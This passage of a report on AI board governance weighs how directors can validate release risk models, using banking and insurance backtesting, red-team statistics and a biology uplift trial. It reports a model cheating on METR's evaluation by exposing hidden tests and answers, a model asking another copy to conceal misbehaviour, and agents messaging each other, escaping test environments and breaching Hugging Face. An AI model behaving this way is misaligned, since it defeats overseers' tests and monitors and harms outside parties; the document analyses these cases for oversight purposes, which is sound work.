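In the example, the directors think a 40% increase is too close to the permitted 50%. They ask for a version with the advanced biology functions switched off for everyone. Tests show that this version doubles an attacker's chance instead of tripling it, so safeguards that stop 80% of the help leave a 20% increase.

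| Entry | What the minutes say in the example | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The monitored online service, with advanced biology functions off | The "stated use" in American banking guidance; the scope in *Safety cases for frontier AI* |
| Assumptions | 20 serious attempts a year, of which one in 1,000 succeeds unaided | EU insurers' duty to justify each assumption |
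| Known weaknesses | No evidence on whether the release attracts attackers; red team worked in only four languages | The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* |
| Safety margin | Measured increase of 20%, against a ceiling of 50% | The conservative assumptions that Clymer and colleagues recommend; directors choose the size |
| Findings that void it | Safeguards stop less than half of the help; a universal jailbreak stays open for two weeks | The insurers' rule on when an assumption is false; OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them |
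| Expiry date | Six months after signing | Adapted from OpenAI's yearly review of its framework; the six months are invented |
| Dissent | One director objects that nobody has checked the number of attempts; the owner's reply follows | The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines, extended here from staff to directors |

A condition is useful only if someone will notice when it is no longer met. The red team can detect when the safeguards weaken, and a named person can be responsible for telling the board. A promise to withdraw the endorsement when a 26th attacker appears would be useless, because nobody at the company could count the attackers. The uncertainty about attackers belongs under known weaknesses, where it should make directors want a larger margin. The expiry date protects against changes that nobody reports.

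The company's lawyers may dislike this record, because directors who had written down that a crucial figure was a guess would find it harder to defend relying on that figure after a disaster. The lawyers might press for vague wording, and a board that agreed would be moving back toward paper safety.

### The case for withholding endorsement

If the weaknesses are serious enough, it is reasonable to ask whether the board should sign at all. The strict view is that a company with no validated risk model has not earned the right to release the AI model. Few people defend exactly this view. The closest statements come from a lawsuit, a social-media post and the developers themselves, and most of them are about developing AI rather than releasing it.

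thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, a security researcher, on OpenAI's training runs. Heelan thinks OpenAI starts from the position that its training must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. He would start from a guarantee that the company will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and allow training only on that condition. If it is hard to give the guarantee and still train well, that is the company's problem. Applied to releases, his argument puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to create the risk. A shortage of methods for validating risk models would then be a reason to wait, just as a drug company with no way to test a new drug would have to wait.

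Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a related argument in court when he asked for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. He argues in the filing that OpenAI admits both that it doesn't fully understand how its service works and that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. thezvi thinks Uthmeier conflates several issues, and reports that some commentators doubt the suit on free-speech grounds. Even so, Uthmeier identifies a difficulty for boards, which can't easily ask for the public's trust while saying that a technology might be catastrophic and that nobody can measure the danger.

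OpenAI accepts similar reasoning for more advanced systems. In late November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". A supporter of the strict view could ask why a lower standard should apply to an AI model that might help with a biological attack next month.

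One answer is that the harm from today's AI models may be smaller. thezvi replies to Heelan that some expected damage is acceptable if it stays well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay. He thinks the situation may be very different if the damage has no such limit. This distinction is more useful to a board than a blanket rule. It would allow conditional endorsement where the worst plausible outcome is damage the company can pay for, and favour withholding endorsement where the worst outcome is an epidemic. It would also favour withholding for some cyberattacks, since few developers could pay anything like the $68 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimated for unrestricted access.

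### A hold with no end date

The obvious objection to the hold is that it might never end. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports a survey of experts, who thought some safety cases for catastrophic risks were possible but comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. At about one major release every 110 days, a company that waited four years would miss about 13 releases. The experts said the main obstacles were a lack of agreed methods, gaps in basic science, and unsolved technical safety problems, and one company's directors can do little about the first two.

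A board can make the hold less open-ended by naming the evidence that would end it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face attack. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that teams could not resume work until their training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes". That hold had no end date, but engineers could work towards meeting its condition. "Validate the risk model" is a poor condition because nobody knows what would satisfy it. "Show that the safeguards stop 90% of the help in an independent test" is much better, although the number of attackers would still be unknown.

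Waiting may also deprive the company of the evidence it needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of an AI model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in later use. A defender of withholding can accept this and still oppose a public release, since the evidence came from internal use. But internal use can also hurt outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so keeping an AI model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

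### Competitors and lost benefits

If a less careful rival releases a similar AI model, the company that waited loses money and influence, and the world still faces the risk. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

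OpenAI's remedy is common standards, and its statement on AI policy also supports mandatory national safety rules. Its proposal on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal mainly suggests measuring perplexity, which is how well an AI model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits such scores are hard to compare between developers, and that outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. OpenAI's proposed international standards would not automatically require approval before a release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Strict rules also face political opponents, who argue that the rules would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model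 behaviour*. A board that withholds endorsement in the near future should therefore assume that its rivals will carry on.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that Altman himself has criticised companies that say they will be responsible only if others are. The competitive argument is still serious, but it has no bearing on whether the risk model is right. A guess about attackers is still a guess after a rival launches. If directors decide to release because a rival will, they should record that reason rather than claim more confidence in the estimate.

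Holding back an AI model also delays its benefits. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from science, engineering and research, including from the same capabilities it tracks as dangerous. A model that can help design a pathogen may also help design a vaccine. Usually, though, the public loses only the new model's improvement over those already available, and only while the hold lasts. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, thezvi similarly argued that people could do without one version. This argument weakens as the hold gets longer, and it would not persuade a patient whose treatment depended on the new version.

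### Restricted release

A company can often choose something between releasing an AI model to everyone and withholding it, though much of this dispute assumes it must do one or the other. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and released it with stronger safeguards.

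In the misuse example, switching off the advanced biology functions halves the estimate and leaves much more room for mistakes:

| | Full version | Advanced biology functions off |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in an attacker's chance, with safeguards | 40% | 20% |
| Extra catastrophes a year | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Extra attackers a year before the total exceeds 0.01 | 2 | 6 |
| Time without working safeguards before the annual total exceeds 0.01 | About three weeks | About four and a half months |

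A company whose last repair took six weeks would exceed its limit with the full version and stay well below it with the restricted one. The directors still don't know how many attackers there are, but their decision depends less on that number. A supporter of the strict view might correctly reply that 0.004 is as unproven as 0.008. If the estimated number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of ten, the restricted version would not be safe enough either.

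Switching off a function for everyone is easier to rely on than limiting it to trusted customers, because testers can measure how switching it off changes what the AI model can do for an attacker. Limiting the function depends on how well the company can recognise an attacker who applies for access, which is much harder to measure. A company can withdraw an online service but cannot recall an AI model that people have already downloaded, so the argument for withholding endorsement is strongest when the company wants to publish the model for download.

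If executives can add customers and restore functions under the original endorsement, a restricted release may also gradually become a full release that the directors never agreed to. The permitted use in the minutes should therefore state how many customers may have access and which functions stay off, and any expansion should require a new safety case.

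## Whether the risk models can be validated at all

The case for withholding endorsement rests largely on the claim that nobody can show an AI developer's risk model to be right. Some risk models can be shown to be right, and the clearest example is the one a bank uses for its trading losses. Every day the bank estimates a loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, and by the next day it knows whether it did. Over a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate about two and a half times. Bankers call this comparison of estimated and actual losses *backtesting*, and each failure an exception or a breach.

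### A year of trading days

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sorts the results into three bands. With four breaches or fewer, the bank generally faces no penalty. With five to nine, it must hold more capital, and the amount rises with each breach. With ten or more, the supervisor automatically raises the capital requirement further or stops the bank using the model.

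The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* explains where the boundaries come from. If each day is independent of the others, the number of breaches follows from the same arithmetic as coin tosses, so the Committee could work out how often good and bad models would land in each band:

| Breaches in 250 days | Accurate model (fails on 1% of days) | Model that fails on 2% of days | Model that fails on 5% of days |
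|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

Even this test is fairly weak. A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of escaping any penalty. The Committee accepts this because it prefers a clear but imperfect rule to one that depends purely on judgement. In the middle band, it also puts the burden on the bank to show that its model is sound, rather than on the supervisor to show that it isn't.

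The test is much better at catching large errors. A model that fails five times too often almost never passes, and one that was wrong by a factor of twenty, as the company's may be in the original worked example, would have no chance of passing. But the company has no equivalent of a bank's 250 trading days a year. Its limit is 0.01 extra catastrophes a year, so a company operating exactly at that limit would expect 2.5 events in 250 years, as many as a bank expects in one year.

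### One year in 200

Insurers have nearly the same difficulty. Article 101 of Solvency II, which the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, publishes as *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, bases the capital requirement on the one-in-200-year loss described earlier. Each year supplies only one observation, so ten years without such a loss are very weak evidence that an insurer's model is accurate. If the model is accurate, the chance of ten such years is 95%. If the true risk is ten times greater, at one year in 20, the chance is still 60%.

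Dacorogna (2017) says in *Approaches and Techniques to Validate Internal Model Results* that insurers will never have enough data to test the one-in-200 figure statistically, because they must usually infer it from 10 to 30 years of records at best. He calls the result a compromise between "pure betting and not doing anything". European supervisors nevertheless approve these models. Insurers' boards sign the applications, so they already endorse a number that nobody can check against outcomes.

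Insurers instead mostly check the parts of the model. One part might generate possible states of the economy and another might simulate hurricanes, and each has its own evidence. To test the economic part, Dacorogna compares many past forecasts with what happened. Each forecast is a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached, and he checks where in that range the real outcome fell. If the forecasts are good, the outcomes should fall evenly across their ranges over time, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth. This test uses ordinary years as well as terrible ones. In June 2007, the model he describes was much too optimistic about where an American share index would stand at the end of 2008. But it gave a fall as bad as the real one a chance of about 1 in 100, whereas a model based on the bell curve would have made it extremely unlikely.

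Banks have a similar check that doesn't depend on disasters. Each day, they compare the profit or loss that the risk model calculates for a trading desk with the figure from the systems that value the desk's positions. Under the Basel Committee's rules, if the correlation between the two sets of figures over 250 days is below 0.7, the desk can't use the model to calculate its capital requirement. A poor match suggests that the model leaves out something that affects the desk's profits.

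An AI developer could do the same. Each quarter, the company in the misuse example could forecast 20 quantities that it would soon observe, such as the hours a red team needs to find a jailbreak, the number of accounts it bans for biology misuse, or the new AI model's score on a test. For each, it would give a range that it was 90% confident contained the answer, so about two of the 20 results should fall outside their ranges. If misses are independent, a well-calibrated team would miss five or more in only about 4% of quarters, while a team whose ranges contained the answer only 70% of the time would do so in about 76%. The directors would soon know whether the people supplying the risk model's numbers were overconfident, though they would still not know how many attackers there are.

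Where insurers lack data on how two risks move together, they ask experts what would happen to one if the other turned out very badly. Dacorogna thinks experts find this easier to judge than a correlation. For AI safeguards, testers can sometimes measure how failures overlap. Two safeguards that each stop 70% of harmful help would together stop 91% if they failed independently. But if 80% of what gets past the first also gets past the second, they stop only 76%. A red team can measure this overlap by recording which safeguard stopped each attempt, or by switching the first one off and trying again.

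EIOPA's *Validation standards* also require insurers to test how sensitive the result is to key assumptions, and its *Validation tools* require them to be able to explain how they account for that sensitivity in their decisions. In the misuse example, a sensitivity test found that the weakest point was the assumed number of attackers. Such a test shows which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true.

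Insurers also run the model again on the same data to see whether the answer changes. This test may be trivial for a computer program, but it would be hard for a risk model that depends on "holistic judgment". A developer could give the same test results to two groups of its staff and ask each to estimate the danger separately. If one group estimated 0.002 and the other 0.02, the directors would learn that the estimate depended on who made it. They would learn less from agreement, because colleagues often make the same mistakes.

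The insurers' practice is a precedent for endorsing a risk model without proof from outcomes. A board can reasonably do this when people have tested the parts and the experts have had to defend the rest. But insurers have decades of claims data on most of the parts, and they don't face a hazard that adapts to their precautions, as AI developers do when attackers look for whatever the developer forgot. Dacorogna asks whether data on the Black Death are still relevant to a model of pandemics today, and an AI developer has to ask the same about attacks from ten years ago.

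### How many clean attempts

Some AI tests are easy to repeat, but even repeated tests can leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose an AI model tries a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the AI model succeeds less than about 14% of the time. An AI model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time.

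A useful shortcut is that after *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*:

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The testers need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to show that the success rate is below 0.1%. One success would raise the requirement to about 4,700. On the simulated corporate network described earlier, where performance was still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens an attempt, 3,000 attempts would take up to 300 billion tokens. A large developer might be able to afford that, but it could not run that many attempts if each one needed a person in a laboratory.

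Direct tests on people would also need too many participants to be feasible. The company in the worked example claims that its AI model doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and they would have to be attempting a catastrophe. Researchers therefore study safer and easier tasks, at which more people succeed, and infer the effect on real attacks from the results.

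These calculations also assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those people will make after release. Three thousand variations on one prompt may provide little more information than a few dozen varied attempts. A clean record also provides almost no evidence about a trick the testers never tried, and a thousand more attempts by the same red team would not help. If someone discovers such a trick and posts it online, the success rate can go from nearly zero to nearly 100% for everyone who copies it.

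The 90% safeguards figure is easier to test because it does not measure a rare event. Suppose a red team makes 200 varied attempts to get help, and 20 succeed. The 95% interval for the share that gets through is then roughly 6% to 15%. Combined with the company's other figures, this would put the estimate between about 0.0012 and 0.003 extra catastrophes a year, well below the limit of 0.01. Sampling error should concern the company less than whether blocking 90% of requests means blocking 90% of the help, since one of the 20 answers might be worth more to an attacker than the other 19 together.

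### An AI model that cheats

Even many attempts are useful only if the testers can tell what counts as a success. METR (2026) had trouble with this in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026. METR wanted to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public AI model it had evaluated with the same software.

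The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same AI model and the same set of tasks. Leaving out the cheating gives the widest interval because it removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

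Each treatment can be defended. An AI model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so a company deciding whether to use it for programming might reasonably count the attempt as a failure. But a company assessing the danger of cyberattacks should not dismiss a model that finds its way into hidden files, because finding a way in is much of what an attacker does. The standard method also gives the lowest estimate, which suits a developer that wants to release the model. The Basel Committee resolves doubt in the opposite direction, by counting any day for which a bank can't calculate its profit or loss as a breach.

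METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using indirect evidence was sensible, and insurers do something similar when they lack data on extreme losses. But this evidence was weaker than a successful measurement, because a trend is least helpful when an AI model departs from it.

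### An AI model that may know it is being tested

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. An AI model that recognises a test might behave better than it does with customers, or show less ability than it has. The 3,000 clean attempts would then be evidence only about its behaviour under test, and adding more attempts would not change that.

Good behaviour by an AI model can be hard to interpret. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the AI model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, since a company that notices clumsy deception has some chance of noticing worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that the absence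 of such evasion is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" and that ruling it out needs deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR got much more of this access at Anthropic two months later.

This problem is worse for risks from AI models that act against their developers than for the misuse example, in which a person supplies the bad intentions. But it could still affect the 90% figure. If the AI model recognises the red team's requests as a test and refuses them more readily, the safeguards will look better than they are. The company can check for this by comparing refusals in tests with refusals of similar requests in its records of real use. If the AI model refuses 90% of the red team's requests but only 70% of similar ones from customers, someone needs to explain the gap before the board relies on the higher figure.

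Real use has already corrected tests in this way, as with OpenAI's model for long tasks. People could make the correction only because they were watching the model work, and only for failures they could see.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from a careful randomised trial that still leaves much open. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant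 was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

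Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect of roughly the size that the company in the worked example assumes. The standard formula suggests that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 320 people in each group, or four times as many as took part. This would be expensive but not unreasonable for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centres.

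The smaller measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest effects on each task could compound in an attack with several stages. If four independent stages each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become almost four times as likely to succeed. Too few people in the trial finished the core tasks to show whether effects compound in this way.

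In the worked example, the company's twofold increase falls within the trial's interval, the validator's threefold increase is a little outside it, and the sceptic's fivefold increase is well outside it. This is some evidence against the sceptic's estimate, but only for novices using AI models from mid-2025. AI models have improved a great deal since then, and the participants may not have got the best out of theirs, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not measure an attacker's chance of completing a whole project.

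Before the trial, a group of subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The first estimate was nearly twice the actual rate, and the second was about five times the actual rate. Overestimating the danger is the safer error, but a developer that takes its probabilities from experts, as Murray and colleagues do, can't assume that the next error will go the same way.

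### Rules to fix before a test

A bank's backtest differs from an AI developer's tests mainly in that bank supervisors agreed in advance how many observations to use, what counts as a failure, and what happens after too many failures. The AEF-1 standard covers how outside evaluators work. A standard like the one for banks would also have to specify how many attempts a test needs, how many tokens the AI model may use on each, how to score cheating, and which result shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

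It might be too early to standardize all of this across the industry. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest score was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so a standard based on those tasks would already be out of date. Rules based on a poor test could also encourage developers to train for it. Still, the Basel Committee also had a weak test, and it decided that one with known error rates was better than none. The same reasoning supports modest rules for AI, such as requiring an interval with every reported success rate.

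A board can ask for rules within its own company without waiting for an international standard. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started work, and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. This prevented them from making the cell culture result their headline just because it looked better. A developer could likewise write down its scoring rules before testing a new AI model and give them to the safety committee. Staff who had not chosen a rule beforehand could find respectable reasons to use whichever of METR's three estimates allowed the launch.

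### The misuse example, assumption by assumption

A validator can't give the company one verdict on its whole risk model, because the evidence behind the assumptions is so uneven.

| Assumption | What validation can achieve now |
|---|---|
| The safeguards stop 80% or 90% of the help | A direct test, valid for the methods of attack that the red team tried |
| Staff can repair a universal jailbreak in two weeks | A check against the company's own records |
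| The AI model doubles or triples an attacker's chance of success | A test on laboratory tasks; only expert challenge on the step from those tasks to an attack |
| One attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI | Expert challenge, using a small number of historical cases |
| The scenario covers the attacks that matter | A search for attacks it leaves out, which can show that it is incomplete but never that it is complete |
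| There are about 20 serious attempts a year | Expert challenge, using whatever the authorities have recorded |
| The release brings no more attempts | Nothing useful before the release, and little after it |
| 0.01 extra catastrophes a year is acceptable | Nothing, because this is a value judgement |

Even perfect historical records would leave the baseline of one success in 1,000 attempts very uncertain. At 20 attempts a year, 1,000 attempts take 50 years. If exactly one of them succeeded, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At the top of that interval, with the company's other figures unchanged, the release would add about 0.011 catastrophes a year and exceed the limit. Real records are even less informative, because failed attempts often go unnoticed and an attacker in 1980 had neither the internet nor cheap laboratory equipment.

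The assumption that the release attracts no new attackers is the hardest to validate. By the validator's figures, two more attempts a year would be enough to put the company over its limit. Even if the police recorded every serious attempt in the world, an increase that small would take decades to detect. If the true average were 20 a year, chance alone would usually put the annual count anywhere between 12 and 29, which would hide a rise in the average to 22. The company can check whether the release still passes with a safer number, such as 40, but that number would also be an assumption.

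## Whether directors can judge a risk model independently

When no test can settle an assumption, someone has to choose a number, such as whether to plan for 20 or 40 attackers a year in the misuse example. The staff who know the risk model best usually work for executives who would prefer the lower figure. Directors can correct for this if they know enough to question the choice and have the time or the staff to do it. They also need to hear bad news from inside the company and be free to delay a launch that would make money.

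### What banks did with their own models

Some of the best measurements of what happens when a company gains from a low estimate of its own risk come from banks. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks after new rules in 2007 let them calculate capital requirements from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the study could compare loans under a bank's own model with loans at the same bank that were still under a standard formula. Among loans under the banks' models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than predicted. If a model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, an error of that size means 25 to 30 actual defaults. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risk that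 the models understated.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks' risk estimates for large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank had to estimate the chance that the same borrower would default, so differences between borrowers could not explain why the estimates differed. Banks with less capital, which most needed low estimates, tended to report lower risk. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach 1 percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third.

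These banks had supervisors, and defaults would reveal some of their errors within a few years. AI developers mostly lack both checks. Even a modest bias could matter, because if the true risk were one and a half times the validator's estimate of 0.008, it would be 0.012, which is over the company's limit. The bank studies can't show that AI developers also understate risk, or by how much. But they give directors a good reason to be most suspicious when the company badly needs the launch, for instance because a rival has just taken its customers.

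In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied whether independent scrutiny helps by scoring large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk functions. The scores used signs such as the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee met, and whether its outside members had banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. This is encouraging for advocates of stronger safety committees, but cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and make safer loans. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations statistically, but could not assign risk officers to banks at random. They also measured the whole risk function, so their result does not isolate what directors add by reading a model.

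### Competence

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has at least two members who could follow a technical risk model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist (Fortune, 2025). Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he has also evaluated frontier AI models for the US government. He keeps a government advisory post, in which he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This doesn't stop him from questioning OpenAI's evaluations as a director.

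In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but added that these were his beliefs, not the output of a model that gives precise or stable estimates. That caution is valuable in a director, who needs to notice when a figure in the staff's report is likewise based on someone's belief.

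His appointment doesn't settle the question of competence, since he specialises in AI alignment, not biological attacks. A committee with one or two specialists may also defer to them on everything technical, leaving the other directors to rely on a colleague's word instead of the executives'. The two members of Anthropic's committee, a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official, have more obvious experience of large organisations than of testing AI models. They could still ask good questions about evidence, but they would need someone to tell them whether the testers' answers were adequate.

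### Time and staff

In May 2026, Kolter testified about OpenAI's safety work in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported on the trial, about 200 people at the company worked on safety, in several teams that dealt with safeguards, dangerous capabilities, alignment and other subjects. The committee that oversees their work consists of part-time directors.

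Not For Private Gain (2026), a critique of OpenAI's governance by lawyers at two advocacy groups, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping the committee. The nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations, but had not appointed a chief executive. Its agreement with the company for staff and other resources is not public, so the committee may get more help than outsiders can see. The critique rates the company as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to support the nonprofit, but does not establish a breach.

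A part-time committee can do little on its own. Suppose four directors each have 12 days a year for this work, and the company makes three major releases a year. Together they would have 16 working days per release, including time spent on incidents, security and meetings. By comparison, METR's six evaluators at Anthropic would have spent more than 300 working days there between August and October 2026 if all of them were there full time. The directors don't have to repeat that work, but they would struggle even to read the results closely.

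OpenAI's leaders see the division of labour differently. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and it would make little sense for the nonprofit to build a second set of laboratories. The committee could oversee the company's research without doing any of its own, but it would still need an analyst who could spend two weeks tracing a figure to its source and whose promotion did not depend on the company's executives. Hiring two such analysts might improve the committee's judgement more than adding another eminent director.

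### Information

A competent director with a staff can still be unaware of a problem if nobody tells her. Two former OpenAI directors described this kind of difficulty during the Musk trial. Tasha McCauley, who served on the board until 2023, said the directors lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

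Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared an AI model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no. If her account is right, even an executive could receive false information about whether a review was necessary, and directors are further from the work than she was.

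This testimony has limits. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, and Musk's lawyers used McCauley's evidence to support his case. Murati had less obvious reason to help Musk, and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023. All three also described events from before the 2025 restructuring, which gave Kolter the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive its directors' information. Their evidence explains why such rights might be necessary, but doesn't show how well they work now.

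The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is a more recent test of whether bad news reaches directors. The warning signs came over two months, according to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

- **12 May.** AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team noticed such messages as early as May but did not understand their significance.
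- **27 June.** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

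The critics argue that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The warnings are easier to interpret in hindsight, since engineers at a large company must deal with many crashed servers. But the decision to resume on 7 July is hard to defend, because by then staff had linked the evaluation to suspicious activity, and the agents had escaped their test environments before. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

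It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee's members about the earlier escapes, or whether they took part in the decisions to continue. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. That is a proper job for it, but this is much easier than interrupting an evaluation that staff think is going well.

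The attack also shows how an endorsement could fail without anyone lying to the board. Suppose that in late June the directors had approved a risk model that assumed the environments for dangerous testing were isolated. Some employees already had evidence against that assumption. Unless a rule required them to report it, the directors would have signed in good faith, and their approval would have been worthless. A board should therefore ask the owner of a risk model which recent incidents contradict its assumptions, including incidents that staff considered minor. The answer should be in writing, so that managers at least have to look for such incidents.

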